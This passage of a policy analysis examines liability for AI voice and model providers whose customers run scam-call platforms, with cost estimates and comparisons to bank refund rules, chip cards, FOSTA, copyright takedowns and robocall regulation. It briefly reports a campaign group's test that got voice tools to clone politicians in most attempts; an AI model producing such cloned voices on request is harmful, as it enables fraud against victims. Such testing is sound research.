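- The gatekeeper can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever other suppliers they could use.
- Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect it at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the cost to innocent third parties.

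Scam calls are a serious problem, and penalties deter few of the people behind them, who are mostly anonymous and abroad. Providers have some reason to act even without a legal threat, since they don't want to be named in a senator's letter. But the victims are not their customers, and providers earn as much from a fraudster's fees as from anyone else's. A company can afford to detect fraud if it hosts its model, but it cannot do so if it has published the model's files.

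The condition about other suppliers is the doubtful one. Kraakman (1998) wrote in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* that gatekeeping against intentional misconduct depends largely on how easily wrongdoers can contract around honest gatekeepers. A company that wants to sell shares to the public needs an auditor whom investors trust, but a fraud platform can use any voice that sounds human, because victims don't ask who supplied it.

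Kraakman, as Zittrain explains, distinguished several roles for a gatekeeper, including bouncer and chaperone. A bouncer refuses to deal with people who fail some simple test, while a chaperone knows its clients well enough to watch and influence what they do. A provider that checks customers at sign-up is acting as a bouncer. Courts and campaigners often seem to want a chaperone, but a company with 100,000 customers who signed up online does not know them as an accountant knows a client. The phone-agent builders described earlier are closer to chaperones because they see the script and the calls.

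When several companies could each interrupt the same scam call, a popular shortcut is to hold liable the one that can do it at the lowest cost. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's work to the AI supply chain and warns that where several parties can each reduce the harm, any party that faces no liability will tend to spend too little. Shavell noted that the shortcut assumes one party's precautions are enough on their own. In a platform like CallFlow they nearly are, because losing either the voice or the language model stops the calls until the operator replaces it. But each provider can then hope that the other will do the checking. According to Huang's University of Chicago dissertation, which reviews this literature, Andrew Tuch's law-review article *Multiple Gatekeepers* found a similar temptation to free-ride where lawyers, bankers and accountants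 who work on the same transaction are strictly liable together.

### Why the provider does not screen

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a court holds the provider liable for the operator's fraud and makes it pay 30% of the loss. Screening prevents $108,000 of loss, so it saves the provider $108,000 × 5% × 30%, or $1,620. The checks cost $5,000. The provider also loses $2,700 in fees, because nine times out of ten it turns away a customer who pays $3,000 a month. Screening therefore leaves the provider $6,080 a month worse off, although it saves victims far more than it costs the provider.

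The provider breaks even on the cost of the checks when it expects to bear about 4.6% of the losses ($5,000 out of $108,000), or 7.1% if lost fees are included. It currently expects to bear 1.5%. The table lists several ways to change that.

| Change | Share of losses the provider expects to bear | Monthly saving from screening | Covers the $7,700 cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | $1,620 | No |
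| It owes the whole loss, as under joint liability | 5% | $5,400 | No, though it covers the checks alone |
| The chance of liability rises to 25% | 7.5% | $8,100 | Yes |
| Courts award five times the loss | 7.5% | $8,100 | Yes |

The 5% and 30% are guesses, and 5% may be too high for an unaware provider, given the rule against recovering pure economic loss. The calculation also leaves out the cost of defending a lawsuit and the bad publicity, which could easily exceed the damages. If two of the 1,000 accounts were as bad as the example, the provider would break even at 4.8% instead of 7.1%. The conclusion therefore depends on how common fraud is, which providers know better than anyone else.

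Responding to a specific report is much cheaper than screening everyone. If a provider spends $100 of staff time confirming the report and then closes the account, it gives up about $3,100 in the first month and prevents $120,000 of loss. It breaks even if it expects to bear only 2.6% of that loss. In a state where knowingly serving the fraudster would make the provider liable for the full amount, a 5% chance of losing in court has an expected cost of $6,000, so closing the account is cheaper. Liability is therefore much better at making providers act on reports than at making them look for fraud.

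A provider's spending on safeguards depends as much on the chance of being found out as on the size of the damages award. Huang points out that a gatekeeper whose job is to block wrongdoers invests more when the police catch more of them, because its own failures then come to light. It invests less when prison sentences are longer but fewer offenders are caught. By the same logic, requiring providers to keep their logs for a year might increase spending on safeguards more than a larger award would, since victims would find it easier to prove which model was used to defraud them.

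### Eleven honest customers for every fraudster

Screening is harder than a detector's accuracy figures suggest because fraudsters are rare. Suppose a provider has 100,000 accounts, 100 of them fraudulent, and its detector catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It flags 90 fraudsters and 999 honest customers, so only about 8% of the flagged accounts are fraudulent.

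A provider that had to pay for every loss would be inclined to close every flagged account. If each fraudulent account did as much damage as the one in the example case, the expected loss from a flagged account would be about $9,900 a month, and few customers are worth that much to a speech company.

Having an employee check each flagged account at $50 would cost $54,450, and if the checks were accurate, the provider would keep all 999 honest customers at $54.50 each. The provider would pay that to keep a call centre that spends thousands a month, but not a student who spends $20, so strict liability would harm small customers most. The provider also ignores the customer's own losses from a mistake, such as those of a clinic whose phone line is cut off on a Monday morning, which are much larger than its subscription.

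The detector is still worth using. If even one of the 90 fraudsters were as harmful as the example platform, stopping him would save $120,000 a month, more than twice the cost of the checks. The problem is that honest customers bear the losses when they are wrongly suspended. A fast appeal, or a rule that lets them recover their losses from a careless suspension, would give the provider a reason to avoid suspending honest customers as well as missing fraudsters.

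### The reward for not looking

Most of the American law described earlier makes liability depend on what the provider knew, which can penalize a company for monitoring. In 1994 Jennifer Arlen described this problem in the case of crimes by employees, and Kraakman (1998) reviews it. A company that monitors its staff prevents some offences, but it also collects evidence that may convict it of the others. If the second effect is larger, the company does better by not monitoring.

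The detector creates the same problem. Suppose reviewers wrongly clear 5% of the 90 fraudsters it flags. Four or five known suspects keep their accounts, and if each is as harmful as the example platform, their victims lose about $540,000 a month. For each account, the provider has an alert on file and a note by the employee who dismissed it. A provider with no detector has no such records, so it may owe nothing under a rule based on knowledge, even though its customers' victims lose $12 million a month instead of about $1.7 million.

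The doctrine of wilful blindness does not close this gap, because it does not reach a company that never built a detector. Zittrain recounts that the judge in the Prodigy case foresaw the same incentive, reasoning that Prodigy would become more passive if customers would not pay enough for filtering to cover the cost of insuring against its failures. Section 230 removed that incentive, but it also protects a service that finds bad content and does nothing.

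Arlen and Kraakman proposed less drastic solutions in 1997. One is to stop plaintiffs and prosecutors from using what a company finds through its own monitoring, as some environmental laws do for audits. Another combines negligence liability for failing to monitor properly with a smaller amount of strict liability for whatever harm remains. A sensible version for model providers would allow a short period, perhaps three working days, to check an alert from the provider's own detector before the alert counts as knowledge. A credible outside report should count as soon as it arrives, because the provider did not have to look for it.

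### Higher prices, refusals and withdrawal

Under strict liability, a provider has no reason to avoid learning about fraud, since it pays either way, though it may still prefer not to keep evidence that helps victims sue. Strict liability can also affect customers. Zittrain notes that the legal scholar Assaf Hamdani argued in 2002 that it would make online gatekeepers too cautious. In *Gatekeeper Liability* (2003), Hamdani weighed the incentive to police clients against the harm to the market that serves them.

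Hamdani's main worry, as Huang summarises it, is that gatekeepers who cannot tell good clients from bad ones raise the price for everybody, and the good clients leave. In the example case, spreading the $12,000 of undetected fraud over 1,000 customers costs each one $12 a month. If half of them leave, the rest pay $24, and more leave. The fraudster stays, because he makes $120,000 a month. The market might not collapse, since most call centres would pay $24 without complaint, but free trials and cheap plans would probably disappear.

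A provider can also stop serving whole groups of customers. Refusing everyone from a country with poor company registers costs the provider little and looks prudent in court, but it leaves honest customers there with nobody to complain to.

### Where the fraudsters go

A provider that turns away a fraudster avoids liability even if the fraudster buys the same service from a competitor. Huang compares this with a levee that keeps a river out of one town and floods the town on the other bank. The towns take turns building higher levees, and both spend more than they should. Competing providers are similarly tempted to be slightly stricter than their rivals, because fraudsters then go to the rivals. Consumer Reports found that some voice-cloning companies asked for little more than a ticked box, so in that market such a race would be an improvement for quite a while.

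The value of screening to victims depends on how soon the operator finds a replacement, as with the bank check discussed under product liability. At losses of $4,000 a day, screening pays for itself if it puts the operator out of business for about a day and a half. If he finds a replacement in an afternoon, screening costs more than it saves, but a fully liable provider would do it anyway.

Some suppliers are beyond the reach of American courts. Weil (2024), who wants liability to be the centrepiece of AI governance, concedes in *The limits of liability* that development may shift to countries with weaker rules. Victims could still sue a foreign developer, but they could not easily collect if it had no assets where they live. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce one another's judgments.

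Developers might also try to avoid liability by publishing their model weights, but experts disagree about whether liability would encourage this. Mackenzie Arnold, of the Institute for Law & AI, told the US Senate in *AI Insight Forum* (2023) that holding developers liable when their model files are stolen, while leaving them free to publish the same files, could encourage them to publish. The policy researcher Dean Ball expects the opposite in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He argues that a company that hosts its model can always take more precautions than one that published the files, so a court comparing the two will always find the publisher's precautions inadequate. In his view, any liability would therefore amount to strict liability for open-weight developers.

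Publishing a model's files is an excellent defence if liability depends on knowledge of a particular account, because the developer has no accounts, but it looks reckless if liability depends on whether the design was reasonably safe. American law now leans towards the knowledge test, which gives a developer worried about fraud claims a mild reason to publish. That is probably a small factor beside the commercial reasons, and the platform operators discussed earlier have mostly kept to hosted services.

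### The argument that liability chills useful tools

Ball makes the fullest case against using lawsuits to police misuse. His main point is that AI is becoming a platform technology, like the telephone network or electricity, on which nearly everything else will depend. He writes that victims of a phone scam cannot sue the phone company, and that nobody would think of suing a power company because a customer misused electricity. In his view, making such a company pay for all misuse would mean making it pay for the faults of civilisation.

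He illustrates this with a thought experiment in which someone in a world of apes finds a spring whose water gives human intelligence, and sells the water. If the seller were liable for everything foreseeable that the drinkers did, that liability would cover everything people do.

This objection is strong against liability for merely foreseeable harm, but it does not work against liability for ignoring a report about one named customer. The telephone comparison also doesn't fully support Ball's argument, because phone companies have legal duties of their own, which were enforced against Lingo Telecom after the fake Biden call. Ball acknowledges that platform industries are among the most heavily regulated in America, so the comparison supports replacing lawsuits against providers with regulation rather than leaving them unregulated.

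He also worries about who gets sued. Manus, an AI agent sold by a Chinese start-up, ran on models from Alibaba and the American company Anthropic. If Manus had harmed someone, Anthropic would have been the easiest company to sue, whether or not it was to blame. This is a fair criticism of joint liability, but a weaker one of rules under which each company pays only its own share of the damages.

Lawsuits are also expensive. Ball cites estimates that only about half of the money defendants pay reaches victims, compared with about 85% under the federal scheme that compensates people injured by vaccines. If half of a $120,000 award reached the 30 victims, they would share about $60,000. This loss matters a lot for compensation but little for safeguards, because a provider's incentive to spend on them depends on how much it pays, regardless of who receives the money.

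Finally, Ball warns that juries with no technical knowledge would write the first standards for AI, in whatever order the cases arrived, and that one bad ruling could set American developers back months in their competition with China. His concern is about building the most advanced models. He accepts that lawsuits can be useful where businesses deploy AI, and a ruling about identity checks at a speech company would be unlikely to slow research.

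### Duties, safe harbours, fines and insurance

Lawmakers can tell providers what to do instead of waiting for victims to sue. Arnold recommended duties to test for misuse, to monitor for harm after release, and to report and respond to it. A duty to respond to credible reports is the easiest to justify, because compliance is inexpensive and few honest customers are flagged. A duty to monitor everything is more expensive and intrudes more on customers' privacy. Rory Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* examines how regulators enlist large firms to police other businesses, and warns that badly designed law gives those firms a great deal of unsupervised authority. A speech company that reads every customer's scripts would have that kind of power.

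Reporting could replace some spending on safeguards. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), on Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum, discusses a proposal for gatekeepers to report suspicions to a regulator early, in return for protection if they act in good faith. Because the threshold for reporting is low, gatekeepers would gain less from ignoring warning signs. A speech provider could similarly ask the bank named in a script whether it knows the provider's customer. The bank could answer in minutes, and the answer would clear many of the 999 honest accounts.

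Fines can enforce a duty even if no victim ever finds out which model was used. Screening costs the provider in the example case $7,700 a month, counting lost fees, or $92,400 a year. If a regulator has a 10% chance each year of catching a provider that doesn't screen, the fine has to exceed $924,000 to make screening worthwhile. But Consumer Reports and the Consumer Federation of America have shown that anyone can open an account and test a provider's safeguards. A regulator that tested every large provider every year could set fines about a tenth as large. Fines work less well on small companies, which cannot pay more than they own.

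A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it takes specified steps. In Ball's version, the government licenses private bodies, which publish safety standards and audit developers once a year. Developers choose whether to join. A developer that passes is immune from tort claims over customers' misuse, unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Consumer-protection law would still apply. Ball lists fraud among the harms the scheme should address.

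The scheme's main weakness for fraud is that immunity is worth too little to providers. A provider that expects to bear 1.5% of $120,000 gains $1,800 a month from complete immunity, and will not spend $7,700 on screening to get it. Fear of legal costs or an enormous verdict might persuade some companies to join, but the value of a safe harbour comes mostly from the liability it removes. Legislators who want providers to use one would have to raise liability first.

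They would also have to watch the auditors. If several bodies compete for developers' business, the least demanding one has an advantage, and Ball relies on the government to withdraw that body's licence. *Compliance Gatekeepers*, by Eckstein and Shapira, studies the outside experts companies hire to check that they obey the law. It argues that enforcers should give companies credit for using such experts only if the experts face a real threat of liability, or at least have to be transparent.

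In fraud platform cases, a good safe harbour would protect a model provider that verifies business customers, tests its detector with planted accounts, publishes how many of them it catches, and handles appeals quickly. It should never cover an account that the provider left open after a credible report. The law should set a deadline for acting on such reports rather than rely on a "gross negligence" test, which parties can spend years litigating.

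Insurance would make a small provider's promise to pay believable. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes Weil's proposal for compulsory cover that scales with a model's dangerous capabilities. Capability is the wrong measure for scam calls, since GPT-4o-mini was enough for CallFlow. A premium based on call volume and account checks would make more sense. Insurers also see claims against many companies, so they could learn which safeguards work, which no provider now discloses. But an insurer that expects to pay out $1,800 a month on a policy has little reason to inspect anything, and a provider whose premium ignores its safeguards has less reason to improve them.

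Liability, insured or not, also does little to get providers to help one another. A company that bans a fraud operator gains nothing by telling its competitors, though all of them would like to know. Weil makes the same point about safety research, which everyone can use once somebody has paid for it. Ball notes that AI companies risk antitrust trouble if they exchange information directly, and that they need a trusted third party to do it for them. A shared list of banned operators would make it harder for fraudsters to switch suppliers than any one company's checks could, but a mistaken entry would shut an honest customer out of the whole market.

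## What intermediaries and AI companies did when liability rose

When a rule made companies in other industries pay a definite share of fraud losses, they spent more on prevention, and some of the fraud moved to areas the rule did not cover. When the liability was vague and potentially huge, some companies stopped offering the risky service. AI companies have mostly changed their products soon after a lawsuit or a scandal, long before any court could make them pay, so it is hard to tell how much of the change was due to liability.

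### British banks

In an authorised push payment scam, a fraudster deceives the victim into making the transfer herself. Since 7 October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most individuals, very small businesses and charities who lose money this way, up to £85,000 a claim. The victim's bank pays her and recovers half from the bank that held the fraudster's account. She does not have to show that either bank was careless. Her bank can refuse the claim if she ignored the required standard of caution, and it can deduct up to £100 from a refund.

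Many large banks had already refunded victims under a voluntary code. Receiving banks faced the bigger change because they now had to pay for half of what their customers stole.

*Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned from Frontier Economics, found that these scams cost about 21% less per month in the rule's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The share of losses that victims got back rose from 54% to 65%. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by 52% to 94%, compared with at most 23% at the five that had received the least. Liability could explain this difference, since the worst firms had the most to lose, but firms with an unusually bad year tend to improve anyway, and some were catching up on basic controls. The rule also applied to every firm at once, so Frontier had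 no unaffected group for comparison.

In an interview with Frontier, one firm that had not signed the voluntary code said its chief executive had led a review of its controls because of the new exposure. It introduced new detection software and held back risky payments, and its losses were about half what it had forecast. Firms that had already been refunding customers said the rule had mostly sped up work they were planning.

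Since October 2023, the regulator had also been publishing figures on how each large bank treated scam victims. Few firms said this publicity had changed what they did, and customers did not leave the banks whose figures were poor. Publicity and liability are rarely applied to the same companies, and here liability seems to have mattered much more.

Some fraud moved elsewhere. Losses on international transfers, which the rule does not cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, though they had been growing since before the rule. Frontier put the firms' extra costs at £44 million to £56 million a year, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If the rule caused the whole increase in international fraud, and slow-to-report scams fell as much as the others, the net result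 is between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. Frontier thinks the true benefit is larger because scams would probably have grown without the rule.

The newer figures are less encouraging. Losses from all authorised scams, including those outside the rule, rose 19% to £576.4 million in 2025, according to Payment Expert (2026). *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that they rose another 22%, to £316 million, in the first half of 2026. Frontier attributes the 2025 rise to timing, because the industry counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, and victims of investment scams can take 18 months to come forward. That explanation fits 2026 less well, because the number of cases rose 25% and about 69% of them were purchase scams, which people usually notice when the goods fail to arrive.

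Data from the Payment Systems Regulator (2026) are consistent with this. Victims have received 88% of the money lost in scams that the rule covers, or £316 million over 18 months, which matches the industry's loss figure only by coincidence. The rate is higher than Frontier's 65% because it excludes claims that banks rejected as outside the scheme. But refunds reached £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, the most since the rule began, compared with a quarterly average of about £62 million over the past year. The fall in fraud may therefore have been partly temporary.

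The Payment Systems Regulator reports no evidence for critics' predictions that customers would become careless and payment firms would leave the market. Banks rejected only about 3% of claims for lack of caution. But this is a weak test of whether the rule makes customers careless, because only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew it existed.

The receiving bank is the best available comparison for a hosted model provider. It keeps an account for a criminal it may know little about, earns little from him, and has no relationship with the victim. However, it bears half of each refunded loss, whereas the provider in the earlier calculation expected to bear 1.5%. A refund scheme for synthetic voices would also need some way to identify the provider, because a transfer leaves a record of the receiving bank, but the victim of a scam call can't tell which company's model produced the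 voice.

The rule would not cover every call from a platform like CallFlow either. If the thief obtains a password and makes the transfer himself, the payment is unauthorised, and older rules generally require the victim's bank to refund it without any contribution from the receiving bank.

Banks complain that they pay for frauds that start elsewhere. UK Finance (2026), their trade association, says that 66% of authorised fraud cases in 2025 began online and 17% on phone networks. According to Business Quarter, the shares in the first half of 2026 were 58% and 16%, but each channel accounted for a third of the money lost. The average loss was therefore about £4,700 for a case that began with a call or text and £1,300 for one that began online. UK Finance wants enforceable duties for technology and telecoms companies. Its members have an interest in sharing the cost, but the consumer group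 Which? (2026) also blames platforms such as Meta's.

### Singapore and Australia

Singapore already makes phone companies share some losses from phishing scams, in which criminals trick people into giving up their login details. Its Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since 16 December 2024, gives banks and mobile operators specific duties and expects them to compensate victims if they breach one, according to the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners. Fintech News Singapore describes a "waterfall" in which the bank is first in line to pay if it failed in its duties, then the phone company if it failed in its own, and the victim bears the loss if neither did.

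One duty requires a bank to block or hold transfers for at least 24 hours when someone is rapidly draining a large balance. The deputy prime minister acknowledged that this has inconvenienced honest customers, in the *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from MAS, the central bank. He also said that victims had made the transfer themselves in 79% of scam cases in the first half of 2025. A year later the share was over 80%, according to *Banks cannot fight modern scams with fragmented data* (Banks, 2026), so the framework misses most scams.

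Its effect on the rest is also hard to judge, because the government does not track how much scam money victims get back, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Amount of recovered and reimbursed to scam victims each year*. Reported scams on certain online services fell by about 37% between 2024 and 2025, as IANS's *Singapore tightens online scam safeguards for major platforms* reports. But those services were following separate codes of practice that do not require them to compensate victims. In August 2026 the government added new codes and proposed higher fines for breaking the law behind them, according to CNA's *MHA proposes giving police powers to order banks, telcos to share information* (2026).

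Australia's scheme is the broadest. In May 2026 the Australian Treasury (2026) announced that the Scams Prevention Framework would first cover banks, telecoms companies and key digital platforms. Most duties begin on 31 March 2027, and one complaints body will deal with all three sectors, according to *Scams Prevention Framework* by ASIC, the financial regulator. Companies will face penalties of up to A$50 million per breach, and victims will be able to sue. The government has also proposed that victims who lose less than A$3,000 should get their money back without a full investigation, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026).

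Australia's scams prevention framework has no results yet, but it could probably reach AI companies more easily than the British scheme, because the Australian government decides which sectors it covers. Regulators also have some power over banks without the framework. ASIC had already won a A$35 million penalty against a bank for failing to prevent scams, according to Financier Worldwide's *Australia’s world-leading scams prevention framework is nearing implementation*.

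### Chip cards in American shops

On 1 October 2015, Visa, Mastercard and the other big American card networks changed who pays when a thief uses a counterfeit card in a shop. Until then, the bank that issued the card usually bore the loss. From that date, a shop without a chip reader generally bore it if the genuine card had a chip. The networks made the change through their contracts, without any new law.

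Visa reported that its losses from counterfeit cards were 62% lower in March 2019 than in September 2015 across all American merchants, and 87% lower at those that had installed chip readers. The overall figure is more informative, because thieves could avoid shops with readers. Visa had promoted the change and wanted it to look successful, but its counting method is unlikely to explain a fall that large.

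Fraud rose online, where a chip does not help. A 2018 Federal Reserve study found that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote card fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Total card fraud increased by about $400 million in the first full year after the change. Some of the online increase would have happened anyway, since people were shopping online more. The networks also extended the deadline to April 2021 for petrol stations, which had to replace expensive pumps.

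The rule worked on shops because it depended on one precaution that anyone could check, a working chip reader, and shop owners knew what it would cost to escape liability. Most of the law that might apply to a model provider is much less precise. The nearest equivalent would make a speech provider liable when a customer who never proved a connection to a bank uses its model to speak in that bank's name. Fraudsters could still switch to open-weight voice models, just as card thieves moved online.

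### FOSTA and the sites that closed

In April 2018 the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA) created an exception to Section 230 that let victims and state prosecutors take legal action against websites over sex trafficking in some circumstances. It also made it a federal crime to run a website with intent to promote or facilitate prostitution.

Some companies acted before the president signed FOSTA. Craigslist closed its personal adverts in the United States within two days of the Senate vote, although many of their users were looking for dates. "Any tool or service can be misused," the company wrote, adding that it could not take the risk without endangering its other services. Federal agents seized Backpage that April, five days before the law was signed, and prosecutors relied on older offences, so FOSTA was not the reason it closed.

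The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in June 2021 that the Justice Department had brought only one case under FOSTA's new criminal provision. No victim had yet won damages under its new civil provision. Prosecutors told the auditors they had little need for the new charge because they had succeeded with racketeering and money-laundering charges. Meanwhile, advertising had spread across many sites, some of which had moved their operations abroad, and the FBI found it harder to gather evidence and locate victims.

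Sex workers seem to have borne much of the harm. In *Erased* (2020), Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf surveyed 98 of them online for the group Hacking//Hustling. About 72% reported that their income had become less stable, and about 34% reported more violence from clients. The respondents volunteered and described changes from memory, and there was no comparison group, so the percentages are unreliable estimates for sex workers in general. But the respondents' explanation, that they had lost cheap ways to advertise and to screen clients before meeting them, is plausible.

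If a model provider cannot easily tell fraudsters from honest customers and earns little from either, it is in Craigslist's position, and broad liability might likewise lead it to drop its cheapest services. But FOSTA was a drastic change that included prison sentences for site owners. A duty to respond to credible reports about named accounts would be much milder.

### What hosts do with copyright complaints

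Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a website that stores its users' material avoids liability for copyright infringement if, among other things, it quickly removes material after a proper complaint. The website's position resembles the warned provider's, because a complaint about one item triggers the duty. The rule also encourages removal, because a host may be sued if it wrongly keeps a film online but usually only annoys the user if it wrongly removes a home video.

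For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield checked a random sample from more than 108 million takedown requests, most of them automated and sent to Google's search engine. In about one request in 25, the material was not the work that the complainant claimed to own. Nearly 30% of requests raised questions about their validity, for instance because the use might have been lawful. Many of those requests may still have been justified, so the 30% figure is not the share of removals that were wrong.

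In 2004, Sjoera Nas of the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom posted a text by Multatuli, who died in 1887, on ten Dutch hosting services. She then complained from a free email account on behalf of an invented copyright owner. Seven of the hosts removed the text, although its copyright had expired long before. The sample was small and the hosts were working under European rules, but they had much the same incentive to remove material to avoid liability.

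False fraud reports would do more damage to a model provider's customers than false copyright claims do to a web host's, because phone calls missed during a suspension can't be restored the way removed text can. But fraud reports should be easier to check, since the provider can look at the account's scripts. The copyright system gives hosts little reason to check claims, and a similar rule for model providers would have the same problem unless customers had a remedy for careless suspensions.

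### Phone companies and robocalls

American phone companies faced a problem much like the model providers'. Each company in the chain that carries a call may know only the companies on either side of it. Some small carriers earned a good part of their income from illegal calls and preferred not to ask questions.

Congress responded by passing the TRACED Act in December 2019. Large carriers had to start attaching digital ratings to calls by June 2021. The FCC also requires carriers to file a plan to prevent illegal robocalls in a public database, and other carriers must refuse calls that come directly from a company not listed there. An industry group traces suspicious calls back from carrier to carrier, and each carrier has 24 hours to disclose where it got the call. These are regulatory duties, so victims collect nothing when a carrier breaks them.

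The overall results are modest. The call-blocking company YouMail estimates that Americans received 58.5 billion robocalls in 2019 and 52.8 billion in 2024. Those totals include pharmacy reminders and other lawful calls, so illegal calls may have fallen more sharply. Complaints to the FTC about unwanted calls fell by more than half between 2021 and 2024.

Action against a known source worked much better. In July 2022 the FCC told carriers to stop carrying calls from a network that was selling bogus car warranties, and by December it reported that such calls had fallen by 99%. The agency had named the companies, so carriers did not have to work out who was a fraudster. Some scammers have probably moved to text messages. Text scams cost Americans a reported $470 million in 2024, about five times as much as in 2020, but they would have grown somewhat even without pressure on phone companies.

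The threat of exclusion probably matters more than fines. Small carriers such as XCast Labs can't always pay a fine, but a carrier removed from the FCC's database loses its business. In August 2025 the FCC removed more than 1,200 companies for failing to keep their filings in order. Nobody could exclude an AI company in the same way, because every call has to cross a regulated phone network but a fraudster can generate a voice on his own computer. The tracing system would be easier to copy. If AI providers marked their audio, a similar 24-hour deadline for answering trace requests could lead investigators to the fraudster's account before the logs disappeared.

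### What AI companies changed

No court seems to have made an AI company pay for a customer's scam calls, so there is no direct evidence of how AI companies respond to that liability. The closest evidence is what companies did after misuse became public or after families sued over deaths.

| Company and date | What had just happened | What the company announced |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, January 2023 | Internet users made celebrity voices say offensive things | Voice cloning only for paying accounts |
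| ElevenLabs, early 2024 | The fake Biden call | A block on cloning the voices of American and British election candidates |
| Character.AI, October 2024 | The mother of a 14-year-old sued over his suicide | Stricter filters for minors, and a reminder after an hour's use |
| Character.AI, October 2025 | More lawsuits, an FTC inquiry and a Senate bill | No open-ended chats for under-18s |
| OpenAI, September 2025 | The parents of Adam Raine, 16, sued over his suicide | Parental controls and a system to estimate users' ages |

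Liability had little to do with ElevenLabs' changes. Regulators punished the consultant behind the Biden call and the company that carried it but took no action against ElevenLabs. ElevenLabs had a strong commercial reason to act. In the same week as the call, it announced that investors valued it at $1.1 billion, and it hoped to sell to publishers and large businesses, which would not want to be associated with election fraud.

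The block seems to have worked for the people it covered. In May 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published tests in which it tried to make six tools produce false statements in the voices of eight politicians. It succeeded in 193 of 240 attempts. Only ElevenLabs blocked the American and British politicians, in the countries where fakes would have brought the worst publicity, but it let the group clone politicians from elsewhere in Europe.

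Lawsuits probably had more influence on Character.AI. It announced its first changes on the day the Garcia suit was filed, before a judge could have ruled on anything, though it was presumably also responding to the publicity. Its biggest change came a year later, five months after the judge refused to dismiss the case. By then the company had good reason to fear a trial, but it attributed the change to news reports and questions from regulators. The company could also afford the change, since it said that under-18s made up less than 10% of its users. A company facing a lawsuit might prefer not to name it as the reason for a safety improvement, though federal courts generally do not allow plaintiffs to use a later fix to prove that a product was defective.

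OpenAI published a long post about its safeguards on the day the Raines sued, in August 2025, and acknowledged that they could become less reliable in long conversations. It released parental controls about a month later. By then it was also under pressure from the FTC, which had opened its inquiry, and from the Senate, where Adam's father had testified before a committee. OpenAI also had a commercial use for age checks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that they would allow the company to relax its restrictions for adults.

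OpenAI reported that month that an updated model gave undesirable answers in sensitive conversations 65% to 80% less often. OpenAI wrote and graded the tests itself, so this is weaker evidence than an outside test would be, but voice companies have published less about fraud.

These cases probably overstate how quickly a provider would react to a scam victim's lawsuit. The harmed teenagers were the companies' own users, and their parents made sympathetic witnesses. Thirty strangers who each lost $4,000 would attract less attention and have a weaker claim in most states.

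The voice companies' record since spring 2026 fits that expectation. None of the four companies that Senator Hassan wrote to seems to have announced a new safeguard in response. Speechify had less reason than ElevenLabs to worry about its reputation with television networks and banks, because much of its business is reading text aloud to individuals. Its consent checks were still weak in 2026, more than a year after Consumer Reports criticised them.
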